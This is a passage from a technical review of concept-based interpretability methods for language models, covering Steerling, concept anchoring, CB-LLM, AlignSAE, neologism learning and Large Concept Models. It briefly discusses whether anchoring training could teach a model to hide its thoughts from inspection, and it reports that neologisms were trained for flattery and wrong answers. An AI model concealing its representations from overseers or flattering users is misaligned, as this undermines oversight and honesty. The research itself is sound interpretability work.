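The **language loss** is the usual penalty for giving the true token a low probability. It applies only at masked positions, and the prediction comes from the output of the concept layer.

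The **concept loss** compares the known concepts' activations with the Atlas labels. A label covers a whole chunk of text, while the model produces an activation at every token. To connect them, Guide Labs uses an OR rule, which treats a concept as present in the chunk if it is present at one or more of the masked tokens. If $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept *c* at token *t*, the chunk's probability is

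$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Suppose the concept "sport" has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three masked tokens. The probability that it is absent from all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the probability that it is present is 0.64. The penalty is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45, if the chunk has the label "sport", and −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, if it doesn't.

The rule lets the model locate a concept within the chunk but doesn't require it to. One hundred masked tokens with activations of 0.01 each give a probability of 0.63, almost the same as in the example. An activation at a particular word is therefore weaker evidence about that word than it might seem.

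Another problem is that the formula for Steerling's concept loss counts a missing label as a "no", without the safeguard that Guide Labs gave its annotator. If the annotator regularly misses a concept, Steerling learns to miss it too. The protein model was trained more carefully, with a concept loss that ignores missing values.

The **reconstruction loss** trains the discovered concepts to represent what the known concepts leave out. In the toy case, suppose the labels mark sport as present and law as absent. The ideal known part is then the full sport vector, (2, 0). Subtracting it from the hidden state (2.1, 0.3) leaves (0.1, 0.3) as the target for the discovered concepts. They produced (0.2, 0.3), so the squared error is 0.01. If both heads matched their targets perfectly, the residual would be zero. These targets are fairly crude because the labels cover whole chunks, so the ideal known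 part is the same at "the" as at "goalkeeper".

The **independence loss** discourages the discovered concepts from repeating what the known ones already encode. It measures the covariance between the entries of $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ across the masked tokens in a batch, so the penalty rises if a discovered concept becomes active whenever sport does. But covariance detects only linear relationships. Suppose sport takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 at three tokens while a discovered concept takes the values 1, 0 and 1. The value of sport determines the value of the discovered concept, yet their covariance is zero and there is no penalty.

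The reconstruction and independence losses update only the discovered head, so they cannot make the separation easier by shifting the known concepts away from their labels.

### True labels early on, and a residual to the end

At the start of training, the known head's activations are close to guesses, so the rest of the model would learn from noise if it had to rely on them. Guide Labs therefore used teacher forcing, replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true labels during training. It did this every time at first, then lowered the rate to 50 per cent by halfway through training. The discovered concepts have no labels, so the company substituted their reconstruction target and lowered the rate more slowly.

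Teacher forcing also limits leakage, in which a concept's activation carries information that its label doesn't describe. The language loss encourages leakage when the extra information helps to predict words. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the logit would still be correct, but a reader who trusted the label would miss part of the reason for the prediction. When the true labels replace the activations, the model can't use the activations to pass on such information.

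Koh and colleagues had avoided the problem by training the concept detector separately and always giving the next part of the model true concepts. Guide Labs thought this would leave a language model unprepared for use, when it has only its own predictions. But in a test on small models, lowering the rate of true concepts to zero early in training clearly harmed the concept vectors. A language model rated how well each vector pointed towards related words on a scale from 1 to 5. The average stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the rate stayed at 50 per cent.

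Guide Labs originally planned to leave out the residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design that passed only the known and discovered parts to the output, so that every prediction had to go through concepts. In later tests, small models without the residual predicted text worse from the beginning and never caught up. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a passage, they scored about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for models with the residual. This was a substantial loss, since guessing would give 25 per cent.

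Guide Labs kept the residual but tried to make the model rely on it less. During training, it used dropout to randomly remove an average of about a tenth of the residual, so the concepts had to carry enough information for the model to work without the missing part.

Removing the residual would not have made Steerling fully readable, because three-quarters of its concepts are discovered ones, which have no labels when training begins. A prediction can pass entirely through concepts and still depend mostly on ones that nobody has named.

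### The training run and its repair

Guide Labs trained Steerling on about 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 A100 graphics processors for about 21 days. About 84 per cent of the text came from Nemotron-CC-HQ, a filtered collection of web pages and machine-written question-and-answer versions of them. Training finished without a breakdown, but the model had several faults.

The clearest problem was a fall in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The score peaked around the middle of the run, then dropped by about a quarter to 29.8 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Madsen and colleagues blame the masking schedule, which gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20 to 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the model has little context for its predictions. The schedule had done slightly better in a small experiment,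 and the harm became visible only in the full run.

They tested this explanation by training the finished model for another 10 billion tokens, once with heavy masking and once with masking rates spread evenly around 50 per cent. The MMLU score fell to 28.0 per cent with heavy masking and rose to 41.6 per cent with even masking. Both runs used the same starting model and data, so this is good evidence that the masking schedule was responsible.

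The known and discovered concepts also became entangled. The independence loss stayed low for two-thirds of the run and then rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy masking combined with less teacher forcing, but their only evidence is that the changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The training text had also contained little mathematics and code, slightly over 100 billion tokens in total. Guide Labs noticed only at the end that the model was weak in these subjects, because the tests it ran during training didn't cover them. The model also didn't respond reliably when researchers strengthened a concept to steer its writing.

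To repair these faults, Guide Labs trained the model on another 150 billion tokens. It first compared four mixtures of text in short runs and chose the only one that improved every benchmark. About 20 per cent of the new text was code and 11 per cent came from a mathematics collection. The company spread the masking rates evenly and added short phases of training for steering. It also changed the concept layer in several ways:

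- It lowered teacher forcing to zero, so that the model relied entirely on its own predicted concepts, as it must in use.
- It raised the dropout rate for the residual from 10 to 30 per cent.
- It extended the independence loss to the residual, which had previously been free to repeat what the known concepts encoded.
- It kept only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones at each token, so that an explanation lists at most 160 concepts instead of almost 135,000.

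Results improved on every measure in this table. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks.

| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.8% | 46.4% |
| GSM8K | 14.0% | 44.4% |
| HumanEval | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| MBPP | 0.4% | 11.0% |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 |

The repair largely worked for general knowledge and mathematics, but programming remained weak. It also lowered the independence loss modestly, but when Guide Labs next trained the model to follow instructions, using dialogues labelled with concepts, the loss rose to 2.86. This is well above its level before the repair, which means the model's known and discovered parts now overlap more than they did then. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the concepts in an assistant's reply may differ more from those in the surrounding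 text than they do in ordinary documents, but they haven't tested this.

Guide Labs sells a product built on Steerling, so it has a commercial interest in these results. But it has published the faults in detail, including choices that looked good in small experiments and failed at full scale. Some of the small-scale findings about concept layers will probably fail in the same way for anyone who builds a similar model.

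### Fixing only a few concepts in place

Steerling required labels for more than a trillion tokens. Someone who only wants control over a few dangerous subjects might need far fewer labels. In selective regularisation, the builder chooses a direction in the hidden state for each important concept before training. During training, an extra penalty pulls labelled examples of each concept towards its direction, but doesn't constrain how the model represents everything else.

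*Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* introduced the idea with a small network that handles colours. Fixing the position of red was enough to make related colours gather nearby. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) developed the method further and tested whether they could remove red without harming other colours.

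Their network turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a hidden state of four or five numbers, then tries to rebuild the colour from it. They scale every hidden state to a length of 1 and add a penalty that keeps the colours from bunching together. The anchor penalty for red is

$$1 - \hat{z} \cdot v$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the hidden state and *v* is the chosen direction, here (1, 0, 0, 0). A hidden state that points exactly along *v* has no penalty, and one at right angles to it has a penalty of 1. If the first entry is 0.6, the penalty is 0.4. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples, or 0.09 per cent, carried a label for red, and the researchers made the labels deliberately unreliable.

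After training, subtracting the part of the hidden state that lay along *v* suppressed red. The average squared error in rebuilding red rose from 0 to 0.28, compared with an expected error of about 0.25 if the network produced medium grey instead. Lime and purple were unaffected, but the error for colours close to red, such as orange, rose in proportion to how close they were.

Suppression offers little protection if someone else has a copy of the model, because they can leave it out. Fraser and Wielopolski also tried to delete red permanently by setting every weight that wrote to or read from its dimension to zero. This damaged cyan as badly as red, because training had not kept other colours out of that dimension. They then trained a five-dimensional version with penalties that pushed all colours away from red's dimension early in training, before the anchor pulled red into it. In this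 version, deletion raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact.

These figures come from the best of 60 training runs for each design. Suppression worked consistently across runs, but deletion varied much more in how selective it was. Someone who could train a large model only once would have less assurance of a good result than these figures suggest.

In the forum post *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the researchers respond to the objection that such training might teach a model to hide its thoughts. They argue that the penalty never discourages the model from representing a concept and only encourages it to do so in a particular place. This is a reasonable reply for the version that only attracts examples, but in the version used for deletion, the penalties push every example away from the reserved dimension, although they weaken later in training. The researchers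 also acknowledge that they had overlooked a similar method, gradient routing, which confines a concept to a known place by controlling which parameters each example can change.

The method adds few or no parameters, but it doesn't make the model smaller. It also reveals much less than a concept layer, because it can show whether an anchored concept is active but can't split a whole prediction into concepts. Its main weakness is that all these results concern colours, where similarity is easy to define and labels are clear. A concept such as manipulation depends on context, and people disagree about where it begins.

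Fraser and Wielopolski name Transformers as the most pressing next step. A Transformer has shortcut connections that carry information past each layer, and its attention can fetch the same information again from other words in the text. Either could preserve a concept after someone deletes it from its assigned place. They also don't know how many concepts a builder could fix in place at once before the competing penalties harm the model's main task.

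## Adding concepts to a model that is already trained

Most builders can't afford to train a language model from scratch. Training Steerling-8B took about 160,000 processor-hours, while some conversions of existing models take less than a day. Companies publish the parameters of models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so a builder can start with one that already writes well and add concepts to it. An organisation that has built other software around a model may have little choice but to keep it, because replacing the model could mean rebuilding that software.

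The drawback is that the model's representations are already formed. Steerling had its concept layer from the start of training, so the 32 layers below could learn to produce hidden states that suited the concepts. An existing model may represent sport in several places. If a builder adds a "sport" concept, the model can still use other traces of sport that the concept doesn't control. The builder can retrain the model to remove those traces, but this risks damaging what it does well. Or the builder can leave the model unchanged and use only concepts that are easy to read from its hidden states.

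### CB-LLM as a classifier

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes CB-LLM, a method that converts existing models by adding a concept layer. One version classifies text and another generates it.

For the classifier, they asked ChatGPT to list typical features of each category. The list for negative Yelp reviews, for example, includes "Rude staff" and "Unattractive store layout". Each dataset ended up with between 208 and 476 concepts. To score them, a small network turns the text and every concept name into vectors of the same length. The score of concept $c_j$ for text $x$ is the product of the two vectors:

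$$S_j(x) = E(c_j) \cdot E(x)$$

Scoring 560,000 texts this way took about 1.6 hours, while an eight-billion-parameter language model needed more than eight hours to label 1,000 of them.

These scores are rough, so Sun and colleagues corrected them using the correct category of each training text. They set a score to zero if it was negative or if the concept came from the list for a different category. Suppose a negative review praises the lobster but complains about the bill, and scores 0.5 for "Amazing flavors" and 0.4 for "Overpriced". The correction keeps the 0.4 and changes the 0.5 to zero, because "Amazing flavors" is on the positive list.

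They then added a layer with one neuron per concept and trained it, together with the base model, to reproduce the corrected scores. A final linear layer turns the neurons' activations into a score for each category. A penalty pushes most of that layer's weights to zero, so each category depends on relatively few concepts.

The base model in the main tests was RoBERTa, which is designed for analysing text. The table shows the percentage of texts that each version classified correctly.

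| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews, positive or negative) | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp (reviews, positive or negative) | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| AG News (four topics) | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia (14 kinds of thing) | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

With the correction, the converted model is about as accurate as the ordinary one. The accuracy gap on AG News was wider with GPT-2 as the base, at nearly two points.

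The correction makes these results less impressive than they look. It uses the correct category to adjust the concept scores, so the layer can learn to activate concepts that fit the category whether or not they fit the text. This is a form of leakage, and it is visible in the explanations Sun and colleagues print. The five most important concepts for a story about China's mobile phone network reaching ethnic minorities include "3D printing and additive manufacturing", and those for a report of a baseball game include "sports science breakthroughs". Both concepts belong to the right category, but the stories don't mention them.

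Some concepts work as labelled. Switching off the concept "Overpriced" changed the model's predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79 per cent of those reviews complained about high prices.

Sun and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the concepts. Each worker saw a concept with the five texts that activated it most and rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched it. CB-LLM averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for the alternative, although the two tied at 3.47 on film reviews. Workers tended to prefer CB-LLM's explanations of individual predictions.

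The study used three workers per question and covered only the five most active concepts in each dataset, so it provides little evidence about the hundreds of others. The paper is also inconsistent about the alternative used for comparison. The main text names a rival method in which a language model labels the concepts, but the appendix describes randomly chosen texts and explanations, which would make the result much weaker.

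### CB-LLM as a writer

For text generation, Sun and colleagues add an unlabelled layer beside the concept layer to carry information missing from the concept list. Both layers take the hidden state of Llama3-8B as input, and a new final layer combines their outputs into logits. Steerling divides the unlabelled layer's role between discovered concepts and a residual.

It contributes most to the model's output, because the concepts in these experiments are just the categories of the four datasets. The model for AG News has four concepts (world, sport, business and technology), and no model has more than 14.

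This arrangement could easily make the concepts useless. If the unlabelled layer also carries the topic, the final layer can read it there and ignore the concept neurons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small linear classifier to guess the concept from the unlabelled layer's output. At the same time, they trained the unlabelled layer to leave the classifier with no idea, by minimising

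$$L_e = \sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept *c*. If it is 97 per cent sure of sport and gives the other three topics 1 per cent each, the loss is about −0.17. If it gives all four topics 25 per cent, the loss reaches its minimum of about −1.39. After training, the builder discards the classifier.

Without this adversarial training, the concept neurons gave much weaker control of the output. But a linear classifier detects only simple traces of a concept, so the unlabelled layer could still encode the topic in a more complicated form. Steerling's independence loss has the same limitation.

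The concept neurons detect their categories accurately. On AG News, the correct neuron was the most active for 94.4 per cent of texts, while an ordinary Llama3-8B trained to classify the same texts got 94.9 per cent right. The gaps on the other datasets were similar or smaller. In a separate chatbot with neurons for harmless and harmful requests, detection was 99.96 per cent accurate.

Conversion harms a model's writing more. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. On Yelp-style text, the converted Llama3-8B scored 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary model trained on the same reviews. On news, it scored 18.3, compared with 12.5. It did better than the ordinary model only on DBpedia. Across these tests and similar ones with Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B, the converted models had higher perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons.

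The researchers consider the difference unimportant because broken text scores around 500. The converted models probably still write grammatically, but their scores are too consistently worse to dismiss the difference. The samples were also only 100 tokens long and began without a prompt, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a converted model keeps its knowledge or its ability to follow instructions.

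### How much of the model has to use the concepts

Three later methods differ in which computations pass through the concepts. *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) sends the whole hidden state through them partway up the model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) leaves the hidden states unchanged but bases the final prediction only on concepts. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) attaches concepts beside a model that computes as before.

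| Method | Base model | Concepts | Output in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Layers | Sentence encoder with six layers | 100 Wikipedia categories | A category |
| Gated Concept Adapters | RoBERTa, ModernBERT, Qwen | Learned without labels, named afterwards | Categories, or one missing word |
| AlignSAE | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 6 or 20 relations from a fixed list | One or two short facts |

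None of these tests involves writing so much as a paragraph.

**Concept Layers.** Bidusa and Markovitch start by running each concept's name through the lower part of the model and scaling the resulting vector to a length of 1. When the model reads a text, the concept layer multiplies the hidden state *h* by each concept vector to get 100 scores. It then rebuilds a hidden state from the scores and passes it to the layers above:

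$$h' = M^{+} M h$$

The rows of *M* are the concept vectors, and $M^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse, a matrix that undoes *M* as far as possible. In a toy case with hidden states of three numbers, sport is (1, 0, 0) and politics is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A hidden state of (2, 1, 3) scores 2 on both concepts, and from those scores the layer rebuilds (2, 1, 0). The third number is lost because both concept vectors have a zero in that position and there is no residual to preserve it. The real encoder's hidden states have 384 numbers, so a layer with 100 concepts loses at least 284 dimensions.

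The upper layers have to adapt to this loss. Bidusa and Markovitch froze everything below the concept layer and trained the part above it to imitate the original model's hidden states, a step they call welding. Welding took 15 passes through the data, each lasting 22 to 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Accuracy hardly changed when a new classifier was trained on top of each version of the model. With a general-purpose set of concepts, the converted model scored 91.8 per cent on AG News, compared with 91.6 for the original, and 90.4 on Yelp, compared with 90.8. An organisation that converts a model may want to keep its existing classifier instead. Doing so lowered accuracy on Yelp to 87.7 per cent, but choosing concepts to suit the reviews raised it to 89.5.

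These figures, like the exactness of Steerling's split, are not evidence that the concepts mean anything. Any 100 vectors covering the same directions would give exactly the same predictions, whatever their labels.

How useful the labels are depends on how the concepts were chosen. A program searched Wikipedia's category tree for categories whose scores varied most across sample texts. Its choices for Yelp include "Nightclubs" and "Vegetarian cuisine", but also "Potato museums" and "Entertainment in Chennai". Bidusa and Markovitch ran no human study. They showed only through examples that weakening the concept "Economy" could turn a negative prediction positive for reviews that complained about price.

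**Gated Concept Adapters.** Ranjbar and colleagues attach small reading modules to several layers of a model. At each token, a module computes a set of concept activations and multiplies each by a gate between 0 and 1. It then takes a weighted average of the gated activations over the text, and the final prediction uses only these averages. The modules don't change the hidden states that pass between layers, so the model can still do most of its computation in a form that nobody can read.

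These are discovered concepts, like the unlabelled ones in Steerling. Penalties push the modules to rely on few concepts and to keep them distinct. Afterwards, two language models propose names based on the phrases that activate each concept most, and a third judges the proposals. Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the names are too broad or misleading.

The drop in performance caused by the bottleneck depended on the task. Two of the rows below use F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms.

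| Task | Measure | Ordinary model | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | F1 | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Sorting news (AG News) | Accuracy | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| Recognising 28 emotion labels | Average F1 | 52.3 | 45.9 |
| Filling in a missing verb | First guess correct | 52.7 | 50.8 |

The drop in performance on emotions was largest for rare ones. The researchers recovered most of it by training RoBERTa on the task, freezing it and then adding the modules, which gave a score of 50.9. When they froze RoBERTa without training it on the task first, the score was 38.0. This is direct evidence that leaving an existing model unchanged has a drawback, because the modules can use only what its hidden states already make accessible.

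The missing-verb test is the closest to writing, because Qwen has to choose from its whole vocabulary. In that test, an average of 546 of its 768 concepts were noticeably active at once, which makes the explanation too long for anyone to check. On toxic comments, the average was 22, which is manageable.

To test whether the predictions relied on the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues removed the ten that contributed most to each emotion. The emotion's probability fell by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 when they removed random concepts. As they point out, this shows that the model uses those concepts, but not that the concepts are meaningful. In a version with the same modules but none of the penalties, the probability fell even more, by 0.37, although the concepts overlapped more and were less selective.

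They also compared their method with CB-LLM on AG News. Accuracy was similar, but CB-LLM's concepts matched single news topics more closely, with a purity of 0.82 compared with 0.51. We would expect this because CB-LLM assigns every concept to a category and sets the concept's score to zero everywhere else.

Ordinary toxicity detectors can react to the mere mention of an identity group. The researchers reduced this effect in the toxicity model by training a small set of adjustments to its concepts. This nearly halved the average change in the model's logit when they swapped one group for another, while the F1 score for toxicity fell by about one point.

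**AlignSAE**, by Yang and colleagues, reserves one slot in a sparse autoencoder for each concept on a fixed list and leaves at least 10,000 other features free. They first train the autoencoder in the usual way, without labels, then use labelled examples to train it to activate the right slot most strongly. Additional training terms penalise correlation between the free features and the slots, and reward slots whose activations help to predict the answer.

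The researchers taught GPT-2 facts about 1,000 invented people, such as their birth date, university and employer, then froze the model. A question about someone's alma mater should activate the "university" slot. With an autoencoder on a middle layer, the right slot was the most active for every test question in a familiar wording and for 91.2 per cent of those in a new wording. With an autoencoder on the earliest layer, the right slot was the most active for 23.8 per cent of questions in a familiar wording.

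Recognising the relation is fairly easy. In a harder task with questions like "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", a simple linear probe also identified the relations almost perfectly. The slots were more useful for changing the answer. For example, adding the "university" slot's vector to the hidden state for a question about a birth date made GPT-2 answer "Wesleyan University". The paper reports a success rate of 84.7 per cent for such swaps in its layer-by-layer results, but 94.8 per cent in its abstract. In the harder task, swaps using the slots succeeded more often than those using the probe, and about four times as often as those using an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

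One ablation test supports the lesson from CB-LLM that a concept can be easy to read and still give almost no control if the same information is available elsewhere. Without the penalty that separates the slots from the free features, the right slot was still the most active for 68.9 per cent of newly worded questions, but swaps succeeded only 4.6 per cent of the time.

AlignSAE is the least intrusive of the three methods because GPT-2 never has to use the slots. This also makes its guarantee the weakest, since an inactive slot doesn't prove that the model is ignoring the concept. The main experiments used simple questions from templates. Yang and colleagues also tried questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reworded, but left them out because many were too indirect for GPT-2 to answer reliably. A preliminary test extended the method to 91 relations, far fewer than Steerling's 33,732 known concepts.

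### Adding a word instead of a layer

Neologism learning changes even less of the model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds an invented word to the vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it. The word can appear in a prompt, but the model can't write it.

The word gets its meaning from examples. To teach Gemma-3-4B a word for single-sentence answers, the researchers took 700 questions and added a request to each that used the new word to ask for such an answer. They paired each question with a one-sentence answer to favour and one of Gemma's usual long answers to avoid. Training then adjusted the word's vector to make the favoured answers more probable. The vector started as a copy of the vector for "accurate", a neutral word, so at first it contained no hint about length.

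The method can also teach concepts that have no ordinary name. In one experiment, a new word stood for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when prompted with the word, and 28 per cent of the time with five examples instead.

More surprisingly, the model can often say something about what a new word means, although it never trained on a definition. When asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that this looked like a mistake, but when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

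Hewitt and colleagues test a self-description by substituting it for the word in this way, which they call plug-in evaluation. They tested both single synonyms and longer descriptions. To produce the longer ones, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the word and had Gemini summarise the answers as an instruction. The table shows how far each prompt moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0 per cent) to that of the training examples (100 per cent).

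| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words work well for everything except long answers. The long descriptions do nearly as well on average, which is good evidence that Gemma's answers contain information about what the words do. Gemini may have contributed to this result, though. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma had not described its habit of using the word "like", and that Gemini inferred the habit from how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers.

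A fluent description of a new word can be wrong even if it passes the test, because the test compares only one measured behaviour, and two prompts can match on that but differ in other ways. For example, the description for wrong answers is an instruction to reply with things like a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters. A judge looking for wrong answers would give such replies a high score, so the description could pass even if the new word normally led the model to write fluent sentences containing false claims.

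The synonym "lack" has the right effect on Gemma, and to some extent on Gemini, but a person reading it would not guess that it meant a short answer. Hewitt also cautions that researchers don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned, and that the ability may be weaker for concepts less closely tied to particular words.

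## Predicting a whole sentence's meaning before its words

The models described so far use concepts to help choose individual tokens. Another approach is to predict the meaning of the whole next sentence as one vector, then find words for it. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) compare this to giving a talk. A speaker who gives the same talk twice may use different words, or even a different language, but the ideas and their order stay the same.

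Researchers at Meta built the Large Concept Model and use "concept" to mean the vector of a whole sentence. Such a vector has no label and covers far more than one nameable idea such as sport, so "sentence vector" is a clearer term.

### From sentences to vectors and back

The Large Concept Model depends on an encoder that turns a sentence into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into a sentence, both introduced in *SONAR* (2023). The encoder computes 1,024 numbers for each token and averages them across the sentence's tokens, as *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) describes. SONAR's training included translation into and out of English for 200 languages, which gave sentences with the same meaning similar vectors whatever their language.

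Suppose a text begins "The old bridge is unsafe. The council closed it on Monday." The system continues it in four steps:

1. A program splits the text into sentences and cuts up any longer than 200 characters, because SONAR reproduces long sentences less accurately.
2. The SONAR encoder turns each sentence into a vector.
3. The Large Concept Model, a Transformer, reads the two vectors and predicts a third.
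4. The SONAR decoder turns the third vector into words, such as "Drivers must take the northern road."

The model then appends the predicted vector to its input and predicts the next one. It stops when a predicted vector is close to the vector for "End of text." Training updates only the network in step 3.

Barrault and colleagues added random noise to the SONAR vectors of 50 million sentences and decoded the results. The 5 per cent of sentences that lost their meaning most easily typically contained web links, references, identifiers or numbers. A predicted vector is never exactly right, so we expect the system to be least reliable on such details.

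### Several ways to predict a vector

The simplest version of the model learns to minimise the squared distance between the predicted vector $\hat{x}_n$ and the vector of the true next sentence, $x_n$:

$$\lVert \hat{x}_n - x_n \rVert^2$$

This is a problem when a text could continue in several ways. Suppose two continuations are equally likely, "The room was empty" with the vector (1, 0) and "Her brother was waiting" with (0, 1). If the model predicts either one, its error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. If it predicts the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), its error is always 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards the midpoint, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

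Barrault and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this. Their diffusion versions start from random noise and remove it in 40 steps, guided by the preceding sentences, so different starting noise can lead to different continuations. One design uses a single network, and another uses one network to read the context and a second to remove the noise. The quantised versions build each vector by adding up entries from 64 learned lists of 8,192 entries each. They can predict either the next entry or the full vector.

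All of these models had about 1.6 billion trained parameters, not counting SONAR's encoder and decoder. The researchers trained them on educational web pages and then on stories. For comparison, they trained an ordinary token-by-token model with 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. The table shows how much the models' stories overlapped with reference stories (ROUGE-L, out of 100) and how coherent they were, as scored by an automatic judge (out of 1).

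| Model | Overlap | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Diffusion, one network | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 33.6 | 0.94 |
| Quantised, predicts the full vector | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| Quantised, predicts the next entry | 28.0 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary model | 34.9 | 0.98 |

Diffusion largely solves the averaging problem, but the ordinary model still did best on both measures with fewer parameters.

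### Results at seven billion parameters

Barrault and colleagues then built a seven-billion-parameter version of the two-network design and trained it on 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 142 billion sentences. After training it to follow instructions, they tested its summaries of news stories from two datasets, CNN DailyMail and XSum. Automatic classifiers produced the fluency and coverage scores below. Coverage is an estimate of whether a summary captures the main ideas.

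| Test | Large Concept Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail, overlap | 36.5 | 35.0 | – |
| CNN DailyMail, fluency | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| CNN DailyMail, coverage | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| XSum, overlap | 23.7 | 20.4 | – |
| XSum, fluency | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| XSum, coverage | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The Large Concept Model's summaries share more wording with the human ones than Llama's do, but they are less fluent and miss more of the main ideas. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may favour the style of ordinary language models, since the classifiers often rate human summaries lower too. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Large Concept Model's summaries also score below the human ones on all four measures.

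The model lost its lead in overlap on longer documents. It scored 26.9 when shortening texts of roughly 5,000 words to a twentieth of their length, compared with 37.7 for Llama. It also wrote much less fluently when expanding a summary into a full article.

Its best results were in other languages. Although the researchers trained it only on English, it slightly outscored Llama on average (20.2 to 19.7) across the six tested languages that both systems officially support, and it reached 30.4 in Vietnamese. This is an advantage of separating meaning from wording, though SONAR had already learned those languages.

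Meta published the training code but no trained model. The forum post *using base lcms to monitor llms* describes lighter versions that outsiders trained.

A successor, *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025), keeps the sentence vectors but changes the training loss. It passes each predicted vector through the SONAR decoder and penalises the model for giving the true words a low probability. The model now receives a larger penalty for a small vector error that changes a crucial word than for a larger error that leaves the wording intact.

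The SONAR-LLM paper also retrained Meta's Large Concept Model designs with Meta's official code, providing an independent comparison. With 1.3 billion parameters, SONAR-LLM scored 19.3 for overlap on XSum, compared with 18.9 for an ordinary model and about 12 for Meta's designs. On CNN DailyMail it scored 16.0, behind the ordinary model's 18.7. GPT-4o also preferred the ordinary model's stories. These were single runs on fairly small datasets, but they suggest that much of the Large Concept Model's weakness came from its training objective rather than its use of sentence vectors.

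Dragunov and colleagues calculate that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than an ordinary model for texts longer than about 4,096 tokens. They assume sentences of 60 tokens, while Barrault and colleagues assume 10 to 20. With shorter sentences the model has more vectors to predict, so texts would probably have to be longer before SONAR-LLM had the advantage.

### Keeping the tokens and adding concepts

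Other researchers still had the model write token by token but also trained it to predict concepts. Continuous concept mixing, or CoCoMix, takes its concepts from another model. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the small model GPT-2.

For each token in the training text, the autoencoder finds the active concepts in GPT-2's hidden state. A program then estimates how much each one affects GPT-2's prediction of the next token, by multiplying the concept's activation by the prediction's sensitivity to it. The most influential concepts become targets for the new model, which learns to predict them from its own hidden state. Its training loss is

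$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

where the two terms penalise wrong tokens and wrong concepts, and λ sets their relative weight. The model compresses its strongest predicted concepts into one vector and inserts that vector after the hidden state for the token. The remaining layers therefore process a sequence that alternates between hidden states and concept vectors.

Tack and colleagues trained models of up to 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. At the largest size, CoCoMix matched an ordinary model of the same size with 21.5 per cent fewer tokens, about 157 billion instead of 200 billion. The comparison counted the concept predictor's parameters, so the gain didn't come from a larger model. In smaller tests, adding the concept vectors without training the model to predict concepts had little effect. CoCoMix also beat a version that inserted meaningless vectors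 to give the model a similar amount of computation.

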